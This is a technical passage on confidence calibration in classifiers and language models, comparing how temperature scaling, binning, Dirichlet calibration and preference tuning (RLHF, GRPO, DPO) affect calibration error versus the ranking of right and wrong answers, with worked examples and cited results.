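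The ensemble's advantage comes partly from accuracy, because averaging five networks changes some of the answers and E-AURC only partly corrects for accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge a similar difficulty with methods that act during training, which can affect accuracy and ranking at once. Temperature scaling never changes the chosen class, so its results don't have this problem. The thesis lists E-AURCs of 0.26 and 0.23 for self-adaptive training on the two larger networks, about ten times the plain values. These are probably misprints for 0.026 and 0.023, because the text describes the method as an improvement.

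The evidence on language models is thinner, and Rabanser and Papernot call it preliminary. They tested Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects), using the probability of the first answer token as the confidence. The larger model had a smaller E-AURC on both, 0.091 against 0.114 on ARC-Challenge and 0.082 against 0.107 on MMLU. They also sorted the MMLU questions by how well people and models agreed on them. For the 4-billion model, E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Much of that difference may come from the part of the gap that no ranking can close.

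For the smaller model, they also compared temperature scaling with an ensemble of five separately fine-tuned copies. They report that temperature scaling lowered ECE but did not change the gap, while the ensemble improved both. Their figures are not fully consistent, since E-AURC on MMLU is 0.122 after temperature scaling but 0.107 for the plain score in their comparison of model sizes. Either the two runs differed in some way or scaling made the ranking slightly worse, and neither explanation would show that scaling improves the ranking.

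## When recalibration does change the ranking

The invariance proof covers strictly increasing functions of a single score. Several common corrections also use other inputs, such as the logits of the other options, the probabilities of single tokens or the question's topic. Others use only the score but decrease over part of its range. Both kinds can reorder answers, and the effect on AUROC ranges from nothing measurable to a gain or loss of more than 0.05.

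### Temperature scaling with three or more options

Dividing the logits by a $T$ above 1 lowers the top probability, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. Write $d_j$ for the gap between the highest logit and the logit of another option $j$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by its largest term gives the confidence

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}$$

With two options there is only one gap, $d$, and $s_T$ rises with $d$ at every temperature, so changing $T$ never changes the ranking of the answers.

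With three options, the sum has two terms, and $T$ changes how much each one contributes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two answers, here called P and Q. P has logits (−2, −3, −3) and Q has logits (0, −0.1, −3).

| Answer | Gaps | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=3$ | Gap to runner-up | Maximum minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 and 1 | 0.576 | 0.411 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Q | 0.1 and 3 | 0.512 | 0.428 | 0.1 | 1.033 |

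P ranks higher at $T=1$ and Q at $T=3$. The last two columns explain why. As $T$ approaches 0, the term with the smallest gap outgrows all the others, since the ratio of two terms is $e^{(d_b - d_a)/T}$. Low temperatures therefore rank answers by the gap to the runner-up, which favors P. At high temperatures, $e^{-d_j/T}$ is close to $1 - d_j/T$. With $K$ options and a mean logit $\bar{z}$, the gaps add up to $K(z_{max} - \bar{z})$, so

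$$s_T \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{z_{max} - \bar{z}}{K\,T}$$

At high temperatures, the ranking therefore depends on the maximum minus the mean, if all questions have the same number of options. This puts Q above P. If the two criteria order a pair of answers differently, the pair must swap places at some temperature in between. P and Q swap at about $T = 1.72$.

The effect can be larger with many options, because the unlikely ones can together have more probability than the runner-up. Suppose two answers are each chosen from 1,000 options. The first leads its runner-up by 1 and the other 998 options by 9, so its confidence at $T=1$ is 0.671. The second leads its runner-up by 3 and the other 998 by 7.5. Its confidence is 0.624, so it ranks lower despite its larger lead over the runner-up. At $T=0.5$ the 998 unlikely options have almost no effect. The first answer's confidence becomes 0.881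 and the second's 0.997, so the second now ranks higher.

### The dispute over image classifiers

Researchers disagree about whether temperature scaling helps. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared pretrained networks with and without it on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They report that scaling "consistently and greatly" improves AUROC. In *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), they had described this benefit as previously unknown.

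Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for telling right predictions from wrong ones, and that temperature scaling does not help. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) extends the criticism to methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs and calls many popular methods "more of a hindrance than a help".

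Separating training methods from rescaling resolves part of the conflict. The large losses that Zhu and colleagues measured come from methods that change how the network learns, and so produce a different network with different mistakes. One such method is label smoothing, which trains the network to leave a little probability on every wrong class. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, label smoothing reduced AUROC from 0.908 to 0.819. For three other kinds of network, it reduced AUROC by 0.060 to 0.084. Yet the ResNet-110's false positive rate at the threshold that keeps 95% of the right answers barely changed (45.0% without label smoothing, 44.8% with it). The damage is therefore higher up the ranking, where wrong answers mix with the most confident right ones. These results don't show how dividing a finished network's logits by $T$ affects the ranking.

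The most useful figures on rescaling alone come from Le-Coz and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*. They fitted each recalibration method on one part of the held-out data, tested it on the rest and averaged over five random splits. The table gives their results for temperature scaling on ResNet-family networks.

| Network and data | ECE before scaling | AUROC before | AUROC after |
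|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.027 | 0.857 | 0.856 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.036 | 0.862 | 0.861 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.136 | 0.842 | 0.860 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.412 | 0.805 | 0.859 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.018 | 0.921 | 0.920 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.066 | 0.858 | 0.857 |

On ImageNet, AUROC rose for 23 of the 26 networks tested. On the two CIFAR datasets, it changed by less than 0.001 for all eight convolutional networks. So Galil and colleagues are right about ImageNet, and Zhu and colleagues, who relied mostly on CIFAR, are right that temperature scaling does nothing useful on CIFAR.

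The difference probably comes from the direction of the miscalibration and the number of classes. The ImageNet ResNet-50 was highly underconfident, and Le-Coz and colleagues found that most ImageNet networks were underconfident to some degree. Correcting that takes a $T$ below 1, which makes the confidence score depend more on the runner-up and less on the many unlikely classes. Overconfident networks need a $T$ above 1, which has the opposite effect. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) tested more than 20 tunable scores computed from the logits of 84 ImageNet classifiers and found that underconfidence made a classifier easy to improve. After tuning, classifiers with similar accuracy ranked their answers about equally well, including some that had ranked them very poorly before. The four ImageNet rows in the table fit this, since the AUROCs start between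 0.805 and 0.862 and end between 0.856 and 0.861. For the underconfident networks, the logits already contained the information for a good ranking, but the softmax at $T=1$ did not fully reflect it.

Label smoothing may connect the two sets of results. It teaches a network to leave some probability on every wrong class, which tends to make the network underconfident, so a low temperature may recover some of the ranking that Zhu and colleagues saw label smoothing destroy. This is a guess, because they measured that loss on CIFAR and the large gains from temperature scaling are on ImageNet.

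Temperature scaling can swap two answers if their sums $\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}$ cross anywhere between 1 and the fitted $T$. P and Q swap at every temperature above 1.72, and small changes to their logits would not prevent it. Rabanser and Papernot accept that temperature scaling can help but call the effect inherently limited. They argue that it can reorder only a "vanishingly small" subset of inputs, those for which the two sums are exactly equal at the relevant temperature. Ties at one particular temperature are indeed rare, but a swap doesn't require one there. The ResNet-50 result also contradicts their claim. Temperature scaling leaves every prediction unchanged, so a gain of 0.054 in AUROC means that at least 5.4% of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer changed order. Rabanser and Papernot's own experiments showed almost no effect, but they used networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy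 and tested on CIFAR and photographs of cars, so they don't show how large the effect is on underconfident networks with 1,000 classes.

A language model that answers multiple-choice questions is closer to the cases with few classes. Le-Coz and colleagues also tested two versions each of T5 and RoBERTa on four classification tasks with three or ten classes, and temperature scaling changed AUROC by between −0.006 and +0.003. Effects should be about this size when the softmax runs over four answer letters. If it runs over the model's whole vocabulary, tens of thousands of other tokens enter the sum, and the many-option example becomes relevant again.

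### Temperature applied to each token

The order can also change when answers have more than one token. Suppose a team keeps a model's answers fixed, divides the logits at every token by $T$ and recomputes the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This could reverse the order of two answers even if the model had only two options at each token. In the next table, both answers have two tokens.

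| Answer | Token probabilities, $T=1$ | Geometric mean | Token probabilities, $T=2$ | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.667, 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Uneven | 0.99, 0.60 | 0.771 | 0.909, 0.551 | 0.707 |

Changing the temperature preserves the order of any two single tokens here, but not the order of the answers' average log-probabilities. A token's log-probability flattens out as its gap grows, so at $T=1$ the uneven answer gains little from its very safe token. A higher temperature moves both of its tokens to a steeper part of the curve, where the safe token's large gap raises the average more. At very low temperatures, answers are ranked by their weakest token, which favors the even answer (a gap of 1.39 against 0.41). At very high temperatures, they are ranked by their average gap over all tokens, which favors the uneven answer (2.50 against 1.39).

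Temperature scaling can also change the ranking when answers differ in length and the score is the product of their token probabilities. At a very high temperature, every token's probability approaches $1/V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The product for an answer of $L$ tokens then approaches $V^{-L}$, so every shorter answer outranks every longer one. The geometric mean avoids this, but replacing the product with it also changes the ranking, because the exponent $1/L$ differs between answers. For example, a one-token answer with probability 0.5 ranks above a four-token answer whose product is 0.4, but ranks below it by geometric mean, 0.5 to 0.795.

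A team that wants to change only the scale can apply its correction to the finished score. For instance, raising every geometric mean to the same positive power keeps the answers in the same order.

### Binning, vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration

Histogram binning takes only the score as input but need not be monotone, because a higher bin can be less accurate than a lower one. Suppose we put the ten answers from the first section into twenty equal-width bins instead of ten. The bin above 0.95 now holds three answers, two of them right, so their new confidence is 0.667. The answer at 0.95 is alone in the bin below and is right, so its new confidence is 1, and it now ranks above all three. AUROC on these ten answers rises from 0.708 to 0.896, which is above 0.792, the most that a non-decreasing function could reach. The gain is almost entirely overfitting, because the ten answers are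 spread over seven bins. One correct answer is too little evidence to give a new answer at 0.95 a confidence of 1.

Vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration extend temperature scaling. Vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by its own fitted number, and Dirichlet calibration fits a matrix with a penalty against overfitting. Both can change the probability of one class relative to another, and therefore the predicted class. The next table compares AUROCs from Le-Coz and colleagues for methods that take different inputs. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and MNLI is a three-class task about whether one sentence follows from another.

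| Method | Input | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | T5-large, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.805 | 0.855 | 0.921 | 0.820 |
| Beta calibration | top probability | 0.805 | 0.855 | 0.921 | 0.820 |
| Isotonic regression | top probability | 0.805 | 0.855 | 0.919 | 0.819 |
| Histogram binning | top probability | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.847 | 0.727 |
| Temperature scaling | all logits | 0.859 | 0.863 | 0.920 | 0.821 |
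| Vector scaling | all logits | 0.856 | 0.854 | 0.927 | 0.821 |
| Dirichlet calibration | all logits | 0.856 | 0.853 | 0.927 | 0.823 |
| Isotonic regression, one fit per class | all probabilities | 0.869 | 0.872 | 0.923 | 0.821 |

Beta calibration fits a smooth rising curve to the top probability, much as Platt scaling does, and leaves every AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression on the top probability lowers AUROC by at most 0.002 in these columns, because it creates ties.

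Binning the top probability gave the lowest calibration error in most of the tests by Le-Coz and colleagues. On the CIFAR-10 convolutional networks, it cut the average ECE from 0.018 to 0.004. It also lowered AUROC by 0.074 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and by 0.093 on T5-large. Binning leaves about ten distinct confidence values, and the loss in AUROC is probably largest where most answers are near the top of the scale and share one or two bins. A team choosing among these methods by ECE would therefore have picked one of the worst for ranking. For ranking, Le-Coz and colleagues recommend methods that improve AUROC, such as temperature scaling or isotonic regression.

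In the same work, vector scaling raised AUROC for 16 of the 26 ImageNet networks and lowered it for 10, although Rabanser and Papernot cite the work for the claim that vector and Dirichlet scaling consistently lower AUROC. Dirichlet calibration did fail badly on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. The fitting sometimes diverged, and AUROC for one CLIP version on ImageNet fell from 0.806 to 0.777.

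None of these gains measures ranking alone, though. When a correction changes the predicted class, it also changes which answers are right, so AUROC before and after is computed over different sets of mistakes. A correction that turned a few confident errors into right answers would raise AUROC even if it ordered all other answers as before. The class-by-class isotonic fit has the highest ImageNet figures in the table, but it often lowered accuracy. Temperature scaling avoids this problem because it never changes the predicted class.

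### Corrections that take the topic into account

A model may be more overconfident on some topics than on others. Correcting each topic separately can then improve the pooled ranking, even if the order within every topic stays the same. Suppose topic A has a right answer at 0.70 and a wrong one at 0.60, while topic B has a right answer at 0.95 and a wrong one at 0.90. The right answer from A ranks below the wrong one from B, but the other three pairs of right and wrong answers are ordered correctly, so the pooled AUROC is 3/4 = 0.75. Subtracting 0.25 from both scores in topic B gives 0.70 and 0.65. Both right answers now rank above both wrong ones, and the AUROC is 1.

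The gain comes from pairs that span two topics. Let $A_{ab}$ be the probability that a random right answer from topic $a$ outranks a random wrong one from topic $b$, with ties counting half. Then

$$AUROC = \sum_{a,b} \frac{n_a^+\, n_b^-}{n_+\, n_-}\, A_{ab}$$

A strictly increasing map for each topic leaves every term with $a = b$ unchanged and can change all the others. In a test with 57 subjects of equal size and accuracy, like an idealized MMLU, only one pair in 57 lies within a subject, so these maps can change almost the whole measure. How much it improves depends on how much the bias differs between subjects. A reviewer who handles only one subject gains nothing, because the order of the answers within it does not change.

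Lowering topic B's scores too far undoes the improvement in ranking. If the team lowers them by 0.40 instead of 0.25, topic B's right answer falls to 0.55, below the wrong answer in topic A, and the AUROC returns to 0.75. This could not happen with unlimited data, because ranking by the true probability of being right given both score and topic is the best ranking those two inputs allow. In practice, the team has to estimate a separate correction for each topic from a fraction of its labeled answers, so the corrections for small topics will be unreliable.

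Multicalibration extends this idea from a list of topics to a large family of groups, which may also depend on the network's internal features. Such corrections can help if a second model that sees those features predicts errors better than the confidence score does. Rabanser and Papernot tested this by training a small network to predict image classifiers' mistakes. During training, its advantage over the classifier's confidence grew on CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly at all for ensembles. They report only the change since the first training epoch, so we can't tell how large the advantage was at the end. They also derive an upper limit on the ranking error from this advantage, but the proof drops a factor of $1/c$, where $c$ is the share of questions answered. Restoring that factor makes the limit ten times as large at 10% coverage.

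### Reversing a backwards score

A score can also rank answers the wrong way round. This happens when someone mistakenly uses a measure of uncertainty, such as the spread of the probabilities, as confidence. It can also happen on questions with a tempting wrong answer, if the model is most confident when it gives that answer. A strictly decreasing map, such as $g(s) = 1 - s$, repairs the order. It reverses every untied pair, including those the score ordered correctly, so an AUROC of $A$ becomes $1 - A$ (for example, 0.30 becomes 0.70).

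Temperature scaling can't reverse a ranking because $T$ is positive. Isotonic regression can't either, because its fitted function can't decrease. On a thoroughly backwards score, it gives every answer the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. Platt scaling reverses the ranking if its fitted slope is negative. A team that uses it should check the sign, because a negative slope on a sound score turns an AUROC of 0.708 into 0.292.

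Reversal is worth the risk only when the AUROC is clearly below 0.5. For a score that carries no information, the standard error of the measured AUROC is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}}$$

With 30 right and 10 wrong answers, the standard error at chance is 0.107, so a measured AUROC of 0.40 is less than one standard error from chance. With 600 right and 200 wrong answers, the standard error is 0.024, and the same 0.40 would be strong evidence that the score tends to be higher for wrong answers. Even with strong evidence of direction, the reversed score may not be useful. Reversing the stated confidence of Mistral-7B v0.1 in Tao and colleagues' comparison, for example, would raise its AUROC only from 0.495 to 0.505.

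## What preference tuning does to scale and ranking

If preference tuning only stretched a model's confidence scores, an order-preserving map can repair them. Such a map can't correct changes in how the scores rank right answers against wrong ones. The training objectives explain most of the stretching, and under ideal conditions they should leave the ranking unchanged. The empirical results are less clear-cut, and few of them include a measure of ranking.

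### Three training objectives

Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of questions, each with two possible answers, A and B. A is right on 70% of them and B on the other 30%. If the model is calibrated, it gives A a probability of 0.70.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) minimize cross-entropy. On this group the loss is

$$L = -0.7\log \pi_A - 0.3\log \pi_B$$

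where $\pi_A$ is the model's probability for A. The slope of this loss with respect to A's logit is $\pi_A - 0.7$. Training therefore raises the logit while $\pi_A$ is below 0.70, lowers it when $\pi_A$ is above 0.70, and settles at the calibrated value. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, build their account of calibration on the general version of this result: minimizing cross-entropy is the same as minimizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of distance between distributions, from the training data to the model. That identity is standard. It gives calibrated answers only if the model learns the data well and the data resemble the task. A model that reproduces what people write is calibrated about what people write, including their common mistakes.

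Reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward on this group is

$$J = 0.7\pi_A + 0.3\pi_B = 0.3 + 0.4\pi_A$$

which is highest at $\pi_A = 1$. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, prove the general formula for the slope. For an option $i$ with logit $\eta_i$ and expected reward $u_i$,

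$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

For A this equals $0.4\,\pi_A(1-\pi_A)$, which is 0.084 at $\pi_A = 0.70$ and 0.004 at 0.99. It shrinks as $\pi_A$ rises but stays positive, so the objective keeps favoring a higher $\pi_A$ even past 0.70. This increases reward, because a model that samples A 70% of the time is right on 58% of the questions, while one that always picks A is right on 70%. But the model's probability for A then approaches 1, although A is still right on only 70% of the questions.

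The usual algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), follow this slope with some changes. Both compute an advantage for each sampled answer, which is how much its reward exceeds a baseline, and both limit how far a single update can move the model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Because of that division, rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, so a slight edge in reward produces as strong an update as a large one. The update disappears when every answer in the group earns the same reward. Xie and colleagues sampled eight answers per question, and at $\pi_A = 0.99$ all eight agree on 92% of questions. GRPO can therefore leave the probability stuck close to 1, with almost no signal to lower it.

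Xie and colleagues claim that under repeated updates even slight advantages attract "exponentially more probability mass". They assert this without a derivation, and it depends on the algorithm. Under plain gradient ascent, the odds of A against B grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps once A dominates. Suppose instead that each update maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the previous model. Setting the derivative to zero gives

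$$\pi_i \propto \pi_i^{old}\, e^{u_i/\beta}$$

Each update then multiplies A's odds by the same factor, $e^{0.4/\beta}$, so the odds grow exponentially. PPO and GRPO only approximate this update. The direction of the drift is proved, but its speed is a plausible guess.

DPO learns from pairs of answers, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Its loss is

$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right), \qquad r(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

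where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function used in Platt scaling, $\pi_{ref}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is now a constant that the developer sets. Xie and colleagues argue in words that DPO must push toward overconfidence because it fits preferences and ignores the absolute probability of an answer. With two options, the claim is easy to check. Let $z$ be the log-odds of A against B before tuning, $z'$ the log-odds afterwards and $\rho$ the share of comparisons that A wins. The loss is a cross-entropy over comparisons, so it is lowest when $\sigma(\beta(z'-z)) = \rho$, which means

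$$z' = z + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

DPO learns a calibrated probability that A wins a comparison, but encodes it in the change in the model's log-odds for A. That change equals the log-odds of A winning multiplied by $1/\beta$, and training adds it to the log-odds the model had before. If A always wins, the formula has no finite solution, and the model's log-odds for A keep growing as long as training continues.

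### Why ideal sharpening keeps the order

Suppose the starting model is calibrated, so that an answer with log-odds $z$ is right with probability $p = \sigma(z)$, and suppose the right answer wins every comparison. Then $\rho = p$, the logarithm in the last formula equals $z$, and

$$z' = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right) z$$

DPO has multiplied every log-odds by the same number, and temperature scaling with $T = 1 + 1/\beta$ recovers the original probabilities exactly. RLHF usually adds a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the same calibrated start, a reward of 1 for right answers and a penalty weight $\beta$, the best solution is

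$$z' = z + \frac{2p - 1}{\beta}$$

which also rises strictly with $z$. The table shows what happens to three kinds of question when $\beta = 0.1$ in both formulas.

| Share of questions on which A is right | Probability after likelihood training | After reward with a KL penalty | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.917 | 0.989 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.992 | 0.9999 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99996 | above 0.9999999 |

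The last two columns are badly calibrated, but their values are in the same order as those in the first, so recalibration can repair them. A single temperature undoes the change exactly in the DPO column but only approximately in the reward column, where undoing it takes a $T$ of 5.9 for the first row and 4.6 for the last.

This result assumes that the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, but people and reward models also respond to wording, length and tone. If style adds 0.3 to A's reward on the 60% questions, A's log-odds rise by a further $0.3/0.1 = 3$ and its probability becomes 0.996, which ranks these questions above the 70% ones. A small bonus can change the ranking because the same $1/\beta$ factor that sharpens the model also multiplies any other contribution to the reward.

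*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives an idea of how large such bonuses can be. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain statements a score of 4.029, statements with a confident marker 0.818 and hedged statements −1.855. Human readers relied on the plain statements 86% of the time and on the hedged ones about 10%, so the reward model's scores reflected a real human tendency. The paper also found that models still generated confident markers more often than hedges at the maximum sampling temperature $T$. That fits the arithmetic, since dividing a log-odds by $T$ shrinks it but cannot change its sign.

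### Scale, shift and noise

A simple model separates the kinds of damage. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a tuned language model. Write the tuned log-odds of an answer to question $q$ as

$$z' = a z + b(q) + \varepsilon$$

The factor $a$ represents the sharpening. If $a$ is positive and the other terms are zero or constant, the ranking is unchanged and a strictly increasing function of $z'$ recovers the original probabilities.

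The shift $b(q)$ raises or lowers the scores of all answers to a question, or to a kind of question, whatever their chance of being right, so it changes the order of answers to different questions. A team that can observe the cause of the shift can remove it, for instance by fitting a separate correction for each topic. The remaining term $\varepsilon$ collects changes that nothing observable predicts. They may come from the particular answers sampled during training or from features of the text that nobody has recorded. $\varepsilon$ need not vary from run to run, but without a way to predict it, no function of $z'$ can remove it.

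Assume that right and wrong answers had normally distributed log-odds before tuning, with means $\delta$ apart and the same standard deviation $s$. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the shift and noise together, unrelated to correctness, then

$$AUROC = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a\,\delta}{\sqrt{2\,(a^2 s^2 + \tau^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\tau = 0$ the $a$ cancels. Starting from an AUROC of 0.80, a shift as large as the sharpened spread itself ($\tau = as$) lowers AUROC to 0.724. If the shift comes from known topics, subtracting it restores 0.80. If it is noise, 0.724 is the ceiling for anything computed from $z'$ alone.

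Whether an effect on confidence looks like a shift or like noise depends on what a team records. The chat format is one possible cause that a team could observe. Tuned models learn to answer as an assistant, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested them only in that role, so it was unclear whether the models were miscalibrated in general or only when following the format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as the user's. If every answer is presented the same way, this effect raises confidence by a similar amount for all of them and mostly harms calibration. If a log mixes the two presentations, the effect can also harm the ranking.

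### When different answers get the same number

Sharpening also compresses the top of the probability scale, where rounding can erase a ranking that the log-odds still preserve. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, into ten equal groups by confidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, nine of the ten groups have a mean confidence that rounds to 1.000, yet their accuracy rises steadily from 64.5% in the lowest of the nine to 99.7% in the highest. The differences in confidence among these groups appear only beyond the third decimal, so logging just three decimals loses them.

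More decimals help only up to a point, because a 32-bit number cannot represent a probability between about $1 - 6 \times 10^{-8}$ and 1. Any probability with log-odds above roughly 17.3 is therefore stored as exactly 1, and in the earlier table the 90% questions reach 24.2 after DPO. Saving the log-probabilities of the competing options avoids this. Ties can also arise because many interfaces return only the most likely tokens. Xie and colleagues retrieved the top 20 and counted any other token as having probability zero. If "No" is not in the list when the model judges its own answer, the confidence becomes exactly 1, whatever the actual probability of "No".

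When a model states the same confidence for two answers, the difference between them is lost for good, because the text contains no further decimals. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on mathematics problems. All three models put most of their stated confidences on a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones, and fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 30 models and 10 tasks, calls stated confidence a "lossy confidence channel" and recommends checking for collapsed distributions before using it.

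The tie formula from the discussion of isotonic regression gives the AUROC lost when a model repeats a round number. Suppose a model states 95 for 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so that 48% of right-wrong pairs are ties. If a finer score would have ordered 70% of those pairs correctly, the ties lower AUROC by $0.48 \times (0.7 - 0.5) = 0.096$.

More reinforcement learning does not easily bring the missing confidence values back. Wang and colleagues' slope formula shows that an option's logit moves in proportion to how often the model already samples it. If a model states one confidence value 98% of the time, the slopes of all the logits add up to at most 0.04 when rewards differ by at most 1. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence. ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, and the number of distinct values per question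 stayed low. Their models were already post-trained before the first measurements, and they give no figures for the base models, so the results don't show how much of the concentration came from preference tuning.

### Base models against tuned models

The earliest evidence on sharpening is encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues ran what they called a quick experiment on models that Anthropic had tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The raw calibration curves looked very poor, but dividing the logits by a single temperature, $T = 2.5$, largely fixed them on three different evaluations. The simple model would produce this result with an $a$ of about 2.5 and a small shift. Since one temperature worked for all three tasks, the result is also some evidence against a large shift between tasks. However, the experiment tested calibration curves, which can look good even when the ranking is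 damaged. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature cannot fix.

The best-known comparison is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023), which shows reliability diagrams for the pretrained and post-trained GPT-4, based on the probabilities of the options A to D on a subset of MMLU. The pretrained model lies close to the diagonal, and the post-trained model departs from it clearly. The report also states that the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. If that also holds for the MMLU subset, the change came from the model's confidence rather than its accuracy. The report gives no AUROC, so we can't tell from the plots whether post-training only changed the scale of the confidences or also disrupted their ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense single this report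 out as an exception among developers' reports.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison by testing three models from one family. These are Mistral-7B v0.1, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version is significantly miscalibrated, and the other two are better calibrated. This is expected from the training objectives, since cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule for the model's probabilities and the DPO loss is not. However, the comparison covers only one model family and again measures calibration rather than discrimination.

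Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, made the same comparison on five multiple-choice tasks across open model families, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen. They measured ECE and static calibration error (SCE), which covers the probabilities of all options, not just the chosen one. They derived confidence in three ways: from the sum of the logits over an answer's tokens, from the smallest logit among those tokens, and from the logit of the answer's letter.

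The result depends on the combination. With the summed logits, tuning improved ECE in some cases, such as OLMo-7B on HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text), while SCE on the same cases rose or barely changed. With the smallest logit, tuning improved SCE for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on two tasks, by 1.3% to 6.3%. With the answer letters, SCE got worse for every model on every task. Oh and Hwang conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration under "stricter analysis conditions". One reason to prefer the letters is that the texts of the options often overlap, but the harm was consistent under only one of several reasonable combinations. They also found that the models kept nearly the same order from task to task, with OLMo-7B always changing most and Qwen2-72B always least. They attribute this to the data and algorithms used to tune each model, which would mean the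 damage depends more on the tuning than on the questions.

In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted the internal state at every layer into probabilities for the answer options and measured how far the tuned model's distribution was from the base model's. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, when the two models chose the same option, their distributions stayed close through all layers, but the tuned model ended up systematically more confident. When they chose different options, the distributions split sharply at an intermediate layer. Luo and colleagues call the first pattern confidence drift and the second process drift.

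Confidence drift resembles the factor $a$, and process drift resembles shift or noise, but only loosely. A changed answer may be a correction, in which case the new score is more informative than the old one. Higher confidence on the questions where both versions agree also does not show that those questions stayed in the same order.

These comparisons show that post-training often harms calibration and that the harm varies with the model and the method of measurement. They do not show how post-training affects ranking, because none reports AUROCs for both a base model and its tuned version. Even if one did, the two AUROCs would cover different sets of mistakes, as happens with corrections that change the predicted class.

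### More tuning of an already tuned model

Xie and colleagues report the most detailed figures that include ranking. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps with GRPO and, separately, with DPO. Both runs used the same data, 5,000 examples from each training set, covering seven tasks and matching exercises in which the model judged its own answers. On four classification tasks, confidence is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all labels. On GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and two versions of the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the model is asked "Is this answer correct?", and confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

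| Task | AUROC at start | After GRPO | After DPO | ECE at start | After GRPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.817 | 0.819 | 0.761 | 0.149 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.803 | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.196 | 0.189 | 0.172 |
| AG News | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.751 | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.101 |
| HellaSwag | 0.809 | 0.807 | 0.850 | 0.182 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| GSM8K | 0.773 | 0.799 | 0.629 | 0.069 | 0.052 | 0.047 |
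| TriviaQA | 0.829 | 0.869 | 0.851 | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.172 |
| TriviaQA with documents | 0.863 | 0.886 | 0.850 | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Average | 0.806 | 0.809 | 0.785 | 0.163 | 0.135 | 0.117 |

DPO improved calibration on all seven tasks but lowered the average AUROC. Judged by ECE alone, the run would have looked like a success. The two measures diverged most on GSM8K, where ECE fell from 0.069 to 0.047 and AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

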